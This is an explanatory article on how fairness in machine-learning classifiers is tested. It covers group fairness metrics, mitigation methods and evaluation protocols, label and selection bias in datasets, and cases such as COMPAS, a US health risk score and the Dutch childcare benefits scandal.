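# How to test whether a machine learning model is fair: biased test sets, aggregate metrics and distribution shift

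## What a fairness evaluation measures and how it is usually run

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether models that make or inform decisions about people treat some groups worse than others, and how to correct them when they do. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. The field grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.

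Researchers have proposed hundreds of bias mitigation methods, which change a model's data, training or outputs to make it fairer. A fairness evaluation is an experiment to test whether such a method works. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, then summarize the differences between groups in one or two numbers. Critics argue that this is often too little evidence to conclude that the method works. Any bias in the training data is also in the test data, and a summary number can hide who gained and who lost. The result may also not hold for other people or places.

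### A lending example

Suppose a bank tests a loan classifier on 200 past applicants, 100 in Group A and 100 in Group B. Group membership is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups being compared (in most studies sex, race or age). Fifty people in each group are creditworthy, and the bank knows which ones. The model decides as follows.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
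| Group A, creditworthy | 40 | 10 |
| Group A, not creditworthy | 10 | 40 |
| Group B, creditworthy | 30 | 20 |
| Group B, not creditworthy | 5 | 45 |

Creditworthy applicants whom the model approves are true positives (TP), and those it refuses are false negatives (FN). Among applicants who are not creditworthy, approvals are false positives (FP) and refusals are true negatives (TN). Two rates follow for each group:

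True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

Group A has a TPR of 40/50, or 0.8, and an FPR of 10/50, or 0.2. Group B has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1. A creditworthy person therefore has a 40% chance of being refused in Group B and a 20% chance in Group A. The base rate, the share of a group whose outcome is positive, is 0.5 in both groups, so a difference in creditworthiness cannot explain the difference in treatment.

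Most fairness metrics are comparisons of such rates.

| Metric | Formula | In the example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (SPD), also called demographic parity difference | share approved in A − share approved in B | 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 | predictions only |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR in A − TPR in B | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | predictions and recorded outcomes |
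| Equalized odds difference | the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap | larger of 0.2 and 0.1 = 0.2 | predictions and recorded outcomes |

The last column matters in practice because a bank can compute the SPD as soon as it has made its decisions, provided it knows each applicant's group. It can't compute the other two metrics until it learns how the loans turned out, and it has to trust that record. The example assumes the record is perfect. If the bank's records of creditworthiness are wrong more often for one group than for the other, both error-based metrics will judge the model against inaccurate data.

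The metrics are also arithmetically connected, since the share of a group that the model approves equals base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. If both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, but the base rate is 0.5 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B, the model approves 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B. The equalized odds difference is zero but the SPD is 0.12, so the model is fair by equalized odds but not by SPD.

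Different sources use the name "equalized odds" for different formulas, so anyone comparing results should check the formulas first. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for fairness metrics, defines the equalized odds difference as in the table, as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rate. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of 341 publications by Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), instead uses "equalized odds" for the sum of the two gaps. Half of that sum is the average odds difference, another common metric. For the bank's model, the three versions give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.15. One version can also show a problem where the others show none. If the model had approved 20 of the applicants in Group B who were not creditworthy, instead of 5, the FPR gap would be −0.2. The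 two gaps would cancel, making the sum and the average zero, but the larger gap would still be 0.2 in size.

### Where a method can intervene

Hort and colleagues sort mitigation methods by the stage at which they act. Of the 341 publications they reviewed, 123 change the training data, 212 change the training process and 56 work on a model after training. The counts overlap because 47 publications use methods from more than one stage.

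Reweighing is a typical method applied before training. It weights each training example by its group and outcome, so that rare combinations, such as a positive outcome in a disadvantaged group, count for more. Reweighing would do nothing in the lending example, because all four combinations have 50 members and so get equal weights. The gap there comes from something other than an imbalance of outcomes between the groups. Relabelling also acts on the data, by switching the recorded outcomes of some people, usually those for whom a preliminary model's predictions are least certain. It usually switches as many outcomes from positive to negative as the other way.

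Fair representation learning trains a model so that its internal features carry no information about the sensitive attribute. Hort and colleagues class it as a change to the data, since one can learn the new features first and then give them to any classifier. In deep learning, the features and the classifier are often learned together, as in *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026). Its network turns each input into a list of numbers and learns to divide the list into two parts, only one of which reaches the classifier. A number stays in the classifier's part if it varies less within outcome classes than within sensitive groups. Training also penalises any statistical dependence between the classifier's part and the sensitive attribute, and rewards dependence in the other part, so that information about the group goes there instead.

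After training, the simplest option is to set a separate threshold for each group. The bank could lower the score that Group B needs until the model approves 50 of its members instead of 35, which would bring the SPD to zero. Whether this also closed the gap in true positive rates would depend on how many of the 15 additional borrowers were creditworthy. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that such methods often require each person's group at the moment of decision. A lender may be unable or unwilling to ask for it.

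### The usual protocol

To test a mitigation method, a researcher randomly splits a public dataset into training and test sets. The researcher trains one model for accuracy alone (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) and another with the mitigation method, then reports both models' accuracy on the test set, along with one or two gaps between groups. The method counts as an improvement if the second model has a smaller gap with little or no loss of accuracy.

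Accuracy needs to be reported alongside the gap because a gap is trivial to close on its own. A model that refuses everyone scores zero on every metric in the table above, and in the lending example it is still correct for half the applicants. Four publications in the survey by Hort and colleagues included a constant model like this as a baseline.

The same survey shows how closely researchers followed the protocol up to July 2022. Of the 341 publications, 324 contained experiments. They used 81 existing datasets, but 48 of these appeared only once, and three dominated. Adult contains US census records from 1994 and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records that ProPublica gathered on defendants in Broward County, Florida. German Credit contains credit-scoring cases. The average publication used 2.7 datasets and two fairness metrics, and 45%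 used a single metric. Among publications that described a simple split, the most common ratios of training to test data were 80:20 (39 publications) and 70:30 (35). Another 47 used cross-validation, which rotates the test part through the whole dataset but still draws it from the same source. Only 143 publications reported how many times they repeated the experiment on different splits, and 70% tested their method on just one type of classifier.

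Of the 308 publications that used any benchmark, 254 compared their method with the original, unmitigated model, which is the minimum to expect. More than a third of the publications on methods that act during training (66 of 184) did not compare their method with any other mitigation method.

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) provides a newer count, based on 95 peer-reviewed studies and a search updated in September 2025.

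| | Hort and colleagues, to July 2022 (324 publications) | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, to September 2025 (95 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77% | 51% |
| COMPAS | 51% | 32% |
| German Credit | 30% | 39% |
| SPD and close relatives | 42% | 26% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 28% | 25% |

The same few datasets and metrics lead in both columns, and reweighing, which dates from 2009, was the method that the newer studies mentioned most often. Differences between the columns are not evidence of a trend, because the two collections cover different kinds of work. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched for work on software fairness, and many of their studies look for bias without trying to reduce it, whereas every publication in the older survey concerns mitigation.

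Work from 2026 fits the pattern. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluates mitigation methods on six tasks, all drawn from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the field as having tested its methods mostly one dataset at a time. That slightly overstates the problem, since two datasets was the most common number in the older survey, but the paper's own design, which tests one method across eight evaluations, is still unusual. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) argues that many researchers choose datasets for convenience or popularity and that few explain the choice, and it offers a larger corpus, FairGround, as a remedy.

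Knowing the dataset's name is not enough to know what a researcher tested, either. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, tried to reconstruct how researchers had prepared their data in 280 experiments from 142 publications. For 132 of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, they could not establish with certainty which features the model had used. COMPAS records race in six categories. Of the 59 publications whose handling of race they could reconstruct, 53 had reduced the categories to two by dropping or merging the smaller groups, and one had left the data unchanged. For German Credit, 10 of 22 publications took applicants' sex from a column that does not contain it. These publications date from 2021 or earlier, but in a further check of papers from 2023 they found largely the same practices, apart from the quick adoption of newer census data.

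The way a dataset is prepared can change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found that nine articles had prepared Bank Marketing, a dataset of telephone sales calls by a Portuguese bank, in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them, once by predictive performance and once by equalized odds difference. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.75 for performance but 0.04 for fairness, which is practically no agreement. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the versions also differ in the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status), and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. Still, a reader who knows only that a method "improved fairness on Bank Marketing" does not know which version was used, and the result may not hold on the others.

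### Three aims, three tests

Even a well-documented experiment can answer the wrong question. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, distinguish three aims in the literature: equal treatment rates across groups, the best possible performance for each group on data like the training data, and good performance on a distribution without the bias of the training data. A single invented result for the bank shows how far these come apart. Suppose a mitigation method changes the model's decisions like this:

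| | Original model | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: creditworthy approved | 40 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Group A: not creditworthy approved | 10 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Group B: creditworthy approved | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Group B: not creditworthy approved | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| SPD | 0.15 | 0 |
| Accuracy in Group A | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy in Group B | 75% | 70% |

If the bank wants equal approval rates, the method has succeeded completely. The right test for this aim is to measure the gap on the kind of people to whom the bank will apply the model. Measuring the SPD does not require recorded outcomes. The bank may decide to accept the lost accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap.

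A hospital that wanted the most accurate diagnosis for every group of patients would call the same result a failure. Accuracy has fallen for both groups, which critics call levelling down, and no additional creditworthy person in Group B has received a loan. The test for this aim is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group and compares it with the performance from ordinary training. It uses a same-distribution test set, meaning test data drawn in the same way as the training data. The size of the gap between groups does not affect the result, so a method that raised Group A's accuracy from 80% to 85% and Group B's from 75% to 76% would pass, even though it would widen the gap from five points to nine.

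Researchers with the third aim regard the dataset as a distorted record of a fairer state of affairs, and they want a model that performs well once the distortion is removed. The table can't show them which model does so, because its accuracy figures are all based on the bank's own files. Suppose the five extra approvals among the recorded bad risks in Group B went to people whom the bank had misclassified. Judged against the correct record, the original model would correctly classify 70% of Group B and the mitigated model 75%, the reverse of what the table shows. Researchers could detect this only with a test set that is closer to the fair state of affairs than the training data are.

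Jones and colleagues do not rank the aims. Each rests on different ethical assumptions, and they leave the choice to people who know the application. They object that much of the literature leaves the aim implicit, so methods built for one purpose are tested for another. Their main example is fair representation learning, whose inventors wanted to equalise the rate of positive predictions. Later researchers used it to raise performance on data from the same distribution as the training data, where it repeatedly did worse than ordinary training. They also used it to overcome distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, with mixed results.

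They don't count how often authors leave the aim unstated. The closest evidence comes from Nepomuceno and Petrillo, who found that only a few of their 95 studies clearly stated a definition of fairness, and that six dealt with the stage of development when the problem is defined. This evidence is indirect and comes from a neighbouring literature, but it supports the same conclusion.

Some authors are explicit. Shkabrii and colleagues name demographic parity as their main objective, report five fairness metrics and prove a bound on the parity gap:

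gap ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

The gap is the largest distance between the average outputs for any two groups. K is the number of outcome classes, d is the number of features left to the classifier, and B is the upper limit on the size of the classifier's weights. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between those features and the sensitive attribute, and c depends on the number and relative size of the groups. When the dependence falls to zero, so does the gap. The theorem guarantees only equal rates, so a model could satisfy it perfectly and still predict badly for everyone. Before adopting the method, a hospital would need separate evidence of how well the model predicts for each group.

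The usual protocol, a random split scored by overall accuracy and SPD, covers only one of the three aims. It tests for equal rates in a population like the one in the dataset. It can test for the best performance in each group only if researchers also break performance down by group. It cannot test for performance on a less biased distribution, because the random split gives the test set the same distortions as the training set. A researcher with that aim needs a different test set, and must specify how the original data are biased before choosing one.

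## What it means for a dataset to be biased

A dataset can only be biased relative to something else, usually data that nobody has. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea as the fair world framework. It has three parts: an unobserved distribution P, the fair world, in which some fairness criterion holds; a process that distorts P; and the resulting distribution P_D, from which the dataset is drawn. The aim is a model that would be accurate in the fair world.

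In the fair world, the most accurate model also meets the criterion, so an apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness may come only from the distorted records. But a model can meet the criterion and still be inaccurate in the fair world. To undo errors in its records of creditworthiness, a bank would have to approve the particular people whose records were wrong. Approving other members of Group B instead could move its decisions further from those it would make in the fair world.

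### Two ideas of a fair world

Let Y be the outcome, A the sensitive attribute and X a person's other recorded features. Favier and colleagues consider two assumptions about the fair world:

Statistical parity: Y is independent of A

"We're All Equal": Y is independent of A, given X

Under statistical parity, every group has the same base rate. Under "We're All Equal", two job applicants with the same experience have the same chance of being suitable, whatever their race, but a larger share of one group may be suitable if more of its members have that experience. Intermediate positions require equal rates only among people who share some chosen subset of features.

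The two assumptions can conflict when applied to the same data. Favier and colleagues invented a dataset of 100 people, which we can read as a company's record of who was suitable for a job.

| Degree | Men recorded as suitable | Women recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| PhD | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

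Suppose the company recorded some people's suitability wrongly, at a rate that depended on their sex and true suitability but not on their degree. Could such errors have produced this table from a fair world?

Under "We're All Equal" they could. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level, as it would be if the men's records were right and the company had listed a third of the suitable women as unsuitable. Correcting the errors would raise the women's overall rate to 15 of 37, or 41%. The men's rate would still be 71%, but this world would count as fair because the remaining difference comes entirely from degrees.

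If the percentages are exact, these records could not have come from data that satisfied statistical parity, with equal shares of suitable men and women. No man with a bachelor's degree and every man with a PhD appears as suitable, which leaves no room for errors in the men's records unless the company reversed every one of them. The men's true rate is therefore 71%. The company can't have missed more than a third of the suitable women, because two thirds of the women with PhDs appear as suitable, so the women's true rate is at most 41%.

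A second invented dataset reverses the result. Among men, the positive rate is one third for bachelor's degrees and two thirds for master's degrees and PhDs. Among women, it is one third for bachelor's and master's degrees and two thirds for PhDs. Errors of the same kind could have produced these figures from a world where men and women have equal overall rates, but not from one where people with the same degree have equal chances. In that second world, women's true rates for bachelor's and master's degrees would have to match because their recorded rates do. Men's true rates at those two levels would then match as well, and so would their recorded rates, but the recorded rates differ. Conditions like these can help to diagnose bias in a dataset, but only after someone has chosen an assumption about the fair world.

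### Label bias and health costs

Under label bias, the dataset contains the right people but shows some of their outcomes wrongly. Favier and colleagues model this with a hidden variable C that indicates whether a person's outcome has been switched. C may depend on the true outcome and the group, but given those two it is independent of X. For a person with features x in group a, the recorded chance of a positive outcome is then

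P_D(+ | x, a) = (1 − m) · P(+ | x, a) + u · P(− | x, a)

where m is the share of the group's positive outcomes that appear as negative, and u is the share of its negative outcomes that appear as positive.

The best-known real case comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra-care programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to identify people with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical costs.

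The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair when judged by patients' costs, but not when judged by their health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the score was a biased measure of need even though it predicted cost accurately. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to access and lower trust in the health system. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those who qualified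 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

The case doesn't fit the formula exactly, because cost is an amount, not a yes-or-no outcome that someone has switched. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* classes it as a mismatch between target and proxy, and argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check. A hospital that tested the algorithm on held-out cost records would have found almost nothing wrong.

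### Selection bias and the Dutch benefits scandal

Under selection bias the recorded outcomes are right, but the wrong mix of people is in the dataset. Favier and colleagues again use a hidden variable, K, which indicates whether the dataset includes a person and which depends only on outcome and group. Its effect is to multiply the odds of a positive outcome:

odds in the dataset = δ · odds in the fair world

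where δ is the chance that the dataset includes a group member with a positive outcome, divided by the same chance for a member with a negative one.

In the lending example, group B has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are creditworthy. If the bank's files list 20 of those 50 as bad risks, the recorded base rate falls to 30%. If the files omit those 20 people altogether, it falls to 37.5% (30 of 80), and the odds fall from 1 to 0.6. Mislabeling people leaves the same 100 applicants in the data with the same features, but omitting them also changes the features of the group, which can make the SPD misleading. Favier and colleagues prove that when selection disadvantages only one group, even a model that is exactly right about a world with equal base rates will generally show a gap on the distorted sample.

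Under both definitions, the distortion does not depend on a person's other features. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. For example, a bank might well make more mistakes about people with short credit histories.

Favier and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a real example of selection bias. The tax administration used a model to select benefit recipients for audits, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The system disproportionately affected people of non-Dutch nationality. According to Favier and colleagues, the model was trained on a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same offence, the register would have contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch people. Favier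 and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the register was a blacklist of 270,000 alleged fraudsters. It covered more than benefits and included only some of the parents in the scandal (DutchNews.nl, 2022). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, being on the list raised a person's risk score, so the list may have been an input to the model, whether or not it was also training data.

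The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the tax administration had also used nationality for an indicator in the risk model, and judged this discriminatory. In 2017 the administration had told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, but the head of its benefits department corrected that statement in 2019. An investigator who looked only for a skewed sample would miss the decision to use nationality in the model. The scandal illustrates how selection bias could arise, but it is weak evidence that selection bias caused the harm.

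### Splitting the input in two

The "We're All Equal" criterion can miss bias in image datasets. If a chest X-ray revealed a patient's sex with certainty, knowing the sex would add no information to the X-ray. The criterion would then hold no matter how badly a hospital had labelled women's scans.

The causal account in Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), *No Fair Lunch*, avoids this by splitting the input. A patient has an underlying condition Z, which nobody observes directly, and a recorded label Y. Some features of the image, X_Z, are effects of the condition. Others, X_A, are effects of group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the pixels that show the lesion and X_A the pigmentation of the surrounding skin. A distribution is unbiased if

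P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In words, the signs of group membership add no information about the label once we know the signs of disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) uses the same definition, and the proof about the limits of fair representation learning also depends on it.

The definition applies to datasets, not models. A model that made no errors on a biased dataset would reproduce the dataset's bias, and a badly trained model can perform worse for one group even when the data are unbiased.

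Jones and colleagues derive three basic ways for a dataset to violate the definition. One is a presentation disparity, in which the same condition looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) varies with A. In their ultrasound example, hospitals in one region refer patients later than hospitals in another, so the disease looks more advanced in the first region's scans. The scans also carry traces of each region's equipment, and a model can use those traces to select which version of the disease to detect. The model will then fail where all hospitals follow the same referral policy.

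Prevalence disparities are differences between groups in how common the condition is, so P(Z | A) varies across groups. Suppose a skin clinic's dataset includes only its own patients, and members of one group have so much trouble getting appointments that they come only with serious symptoms. Malignant lesions might then make up 30% of that group's images and 10% of everyone else's. If some visual pattern is four times as common in malignant lesions as in benign ones, a lesion with the pattern has a 63% chance of being malignant in the first group and a 31% chance in the second. A model can therefore become more accurate on this dataset by inferring the patient's group from the skin around the lesion.

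An annotation disparity means that patients with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) varies. In many chest X-ray datasets, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If the software processes English more accurately than Spanish, it will mislabel more patients at hospitals where doctors write in Spanish. A model can learn to identify those hospitals from their scanners and repeat the errors.

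Annotation disparities are close to Favier and colleagues' label bias, and the skin clinic is an example of selection bias. Presentation disparities match neither of their two processes, because neither changes a person's features. An evaluation that checks only for wrong labels and missing people will miss that one group's scans are systematically blurrier. Jones and colleagues don't consider their own list complete either, and they note that a real dataset may have several of these problems at once.

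### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

All three mechanisms make group membership useful to a model, but the model can use it only if the input reveals the group. Subgroup separability is how easily the sensitive attribute can be predicted from the input. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) measured it by training classifiers to predict the group and computing their AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

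| Images (dataset) | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.89 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-ray (MIMIC) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Separability matters because it affects who suffers from a bias, and whether a fairness metric can detect it. A model's best prediction for an image x is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each:

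P(Y | x) = sum over groups a of P(Y | x, a) · P(a | x)

Suppose 80% of patients with a certain sign are ill in both Group A and Group B, but doctors have missed half of the cases in Group B, so only 40% of its patients with the sign have a positive label. For patients with the sign, a model that can tell the groups apart will predict an 80% chance of illness in Group A and 40% in Group B. With a threshold of 50%, it will miss every ill patient in Group B who has the sign, and the gap in true positive rates will be obvious on correctly labelled test data.

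If the model can't tell the groups apart, it gives everyone the same prediction. With groups of equal size, this prediction is 60%, so the model diagnoses patients in both groups and the bias does no harm. If Group B makes up 80% of the data, the prediction is 48%, and the model misses ill patients in both groups equally, so the gap is zero even though the model is useless for these patients.

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in the training data, then tested the resulting models on the original labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUC was above 0.9, and mostly for the mislabelled group. The models trained on biased labels also encoded more information about group membership where more was available. Models trained on the original labels showed no such pattern.

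These results fit the theory but leave part of it untested. When separability was low, nobody's accuracy fell significantly, so the experiment did not produce the hidden, evenly shared harm that the theory also predicts. Every combination above 0.9 comes from chest X-rays and every one below it from skin or retinal images, so some of the difference could be due to image type or dataset size.

### Is "unbiased" a moral judgement?

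Under the causal definition, a dataset is biased whenever group membership helps to predict the label, even when it should help. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a set of brain scans that accurately reflects this counts as biased. But a model that ignored the age-related features in those scans would make worse predictions for no good reason. The objection to the definition is that deciding to call a difference between groups a bias, and to remove it, is a moral judgment, and statistics can only establish that the difference exists.

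Jones and colleagues largely accept this. In *No Fair Lunch* they pair an unfair example of each mechanism with a legitimate one. For prevalence, the legitimate example is Alzheimer's disease. For presentation, they note that breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs. For annotation, they describe doctors who consider a patient's age when deciding whether a CT scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease. They argue that observational data alone cannot distinguish the fair case from the unfair one in each pair, so someone with medical and ethical knowledge has to decide. In their later work on fair representations, they assume that the disparities are unfair and state that assumption.

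As a rule of thumb, they also suggest imagining the model being used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference between groups would still be there. If so, the difference is probably fair, and ordinary training is appropriate. If not, the model should learn not to rely on it.

Their strongest reply is that nobody can avoid such judgements. Any dataset fits opposing causal explanations equally well, and the same method or metric can be right under one explanation and wrong under another. Jones and colleagues call this the "no fair lunch" problem. A researcher who reports an SPD without discussing causes has still assumed something about which differences are legitimate, and readers can only dispute that assumption if they know what it is.

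This is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but the rule of thumb doesn't settle the hard cases. To imagine an unbiased setting, people must already know what would be unbiased. What will happen in the real setting is a clearer question, but a different one. If one group struggles to reach a skin clinic this year, it will probably struggle just as much next year, so a model that relies on the resulting difference in prevalence may be accurate for the patients who come. An ethicist could still object to the model. *No Fair Lunch* tells researchers to ask whether a disparity will persist, whether it has a known biological cause and whether an ethicist would approve of using it, but gives no rule for cases where the answers conflict.

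## Diagnosing the bias in a particular dataset

Diagnosing bias in a dataset should start with how people came to be in it and who recorded what about them. Statistical tests can rule out some explanations for a difference between groups, but only after someone has proposed them.

### Where the records came from

COMPAS is the best-documented example. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines it along with other datasets about defendants awaiting trial, looking for errors in the outcome, the sensitive attribute, the other features and the selection of people. The same checks suit most datasets about people.

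The outcome in COMPAS is whether police arrested a person again within two years. Courts want to know whether the person committed another crime, which nobody can observe directly. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so the difference between offences and arrests varies with race. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that arrests for violent crime vary with race too, though some researchers have treated them as free of this problem. Other datasets use failure to appear in court as a proxy for fleeing. In surveys, people say they miss court because of work, scheduling or transport, but they get the same label as people who fled.

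Records of race can also be wrong. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they listed as Black. COMPAS has no category for Pacific Islanders and treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. These errors can distort every comparison between racial groups, even if the outcomes are recorded correctly.

Criminal history is the most worrying feature. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, where police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. Three past arrests told her almost nothing about a Black man, but suggested that a white man was dangerous. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that the average Black person gets a COMPAS risk score 12% to 19% higher than other people with the same criminal history, socioeconomic status and location.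 This comparison assumes that people with the same record have behaved the same way. If police arrest Black people more readily, Black defendants will tend to have committed less crime than white defendants with the same record, and the estimate may be too low.

Who appears in the dataset depends on earlier decisions by judges. The dataset can show whether police rearrested someone only if a judge had released that person. If judges detain Black defendants more readily, the Black defendants who remain in the data are an unusual group.

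The file may also contain mistakes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes how ProPublica linked defendants to court records by name and date of birth, which can cause mismatches. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a larger problem by plotting the dates on which defendants took the COMPAS survey. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had taken the survey by April 2014. It correctly left out people who took the survey later and were not rearrested, but it kept 998 who were. This error raised the rearrest rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%.

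This selects people by outcome, which multiplies the odds of rearrest in the data by about 1.4. The false positive rate did not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest. The share of high-risk predictions that came true did change, so the effect of the bias depends on the metric. Barenstein published the finding three years after ProPublica released the data.

Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic benchmark, and suggest well-designed simulations for those who only want to demonstrate a method. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their criticisms but still reports results on COMPAS, because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on that dataset. It presents the results as a technical comparison and warns that the dataset has no reliable ground truth. This use seems defensible. Such a comparison can show that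 two methods behave differently on the same data, but not which one is fairer to defendants.

### Ruling out explanations

An investigator who has found possible explanations in the history can check whether each is compatible with the numbers. Favier and colleagues derive a test for each combination of their two fair worlds and two kinds of distortion. The hiring records from the previous section, with 63 men and 37 women, show how the tests work.

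Take equal base rates with label bias, which the previous section ruled out for these records because the highest rates at any degree level limit how many people the company can have mislabelled. In its general form, the test confines each group's true base rate to a range, provided the company did not get most of its records backwards:

lowest possible rate = 1 − P_D(− | a) / max P_D(− | x, a)

highest possible rate = P_D(+ | a) / max P_D(+ | x, a)

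Here P_D(+ | a) is the recorded base rate of group a, and each maximum is the highest rate for any combination of features x.

For women, the lowest possible rate is 1 − (27/37)/1 = 10/37, or 27%, and the highest is (10/37)/(2/3) = 15/37, or 41%. For men, both limits are 5/7, or 71%, so the ranges do not overlap.

| Fair world | Distortion | What the records must show | Hiring records |
|---|---|---|---|
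| Equal base rates | Label bias | the groups' possible ranges overlap | fail: 71% against 27–41% |
| Equal base rates | Selection bias | nothing | fit |
| Equal chances for people with the same features | Label bias | one group's rates are a linear function of the other's | fit: women's rates are 2/3 of men's |
| Equal chances for people with the same features | Selection bias | one group's odds are a constant multiple of the other's | fail: three times as high for men with master's degrees, infinitely higher for men with PhDs |

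Based on the last two tests, an investigator can train a model that predicts probabilities, switch each person's recorded sex, and plot the new predictions against the old ones. A straight line is compatible with label bias in a world where people with the same features have equal chances. If the odds form a straight line through zero instead, selection bias from that world is a possible explanation.

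All the tests treat recorded shares as exact probabilities, which is risky with small numbers. The last row of the table fails only because all 21 men with PhDs are recorded as suitable. If men's odds were three times women's at every level, each man with a PhD would have an 86% chance of being suitable, and all 21 would be suitable about 4% of the time. That calculation also treats the women's rates as exact, though they are based on eight women with master's degrees and nine with PhDs. This evidence is too weak to rule out selection bias.

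The range test has another weakness. If each group includes some people who are certain to be suitable and others who are certain not to be, the test rejects label bias whenever the recorded base rates differ. Favier and colleagues expect near-certain cases in most real data. They call the test's conditions unrealistically strict and leave relaxing them to later work.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

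Selection bias could produce any dataset from a population in which the groups have equal base rates. In the hiring records, men's odds of being suitable are 45 to 18, or 2.5, and women's are 10 to 27, or 0.37. If the odds were equal in the population, selection must have favoured suitable people 6.75 times as strongly among men as among women. Some set of inclusion rates can produce any such ratio, so the data alone can't rule out this explanation.

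Two kinds of bias could therefore still explain the hiring records, and they call for different corrections. If the company mislabelled women, five of those it listed as unsuitable were suitable. If it selected them unfairly, and its data on men are complete, there should be about 67 suitable women in the data instead of 10. Alternatively, the records may be accurate and the fair-world assumption wrong. We can only tell which explanation is right with evidence about how the company collected its data.

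An investigator may know the kind of bias in a dataset but not its size. In Favier and colleagues' second dataset, if men and women are equally likely to be suitable and the labels are biased, the true rate of suitability could be anywhere between one third and two thirds. If it is one third, the records must list a third of the unsuitable men as suitable, and if it is two thirds, they must list a third of the suitable women as unsuitable. The same table could therefore come from favouritism towards men or prejudice against women.

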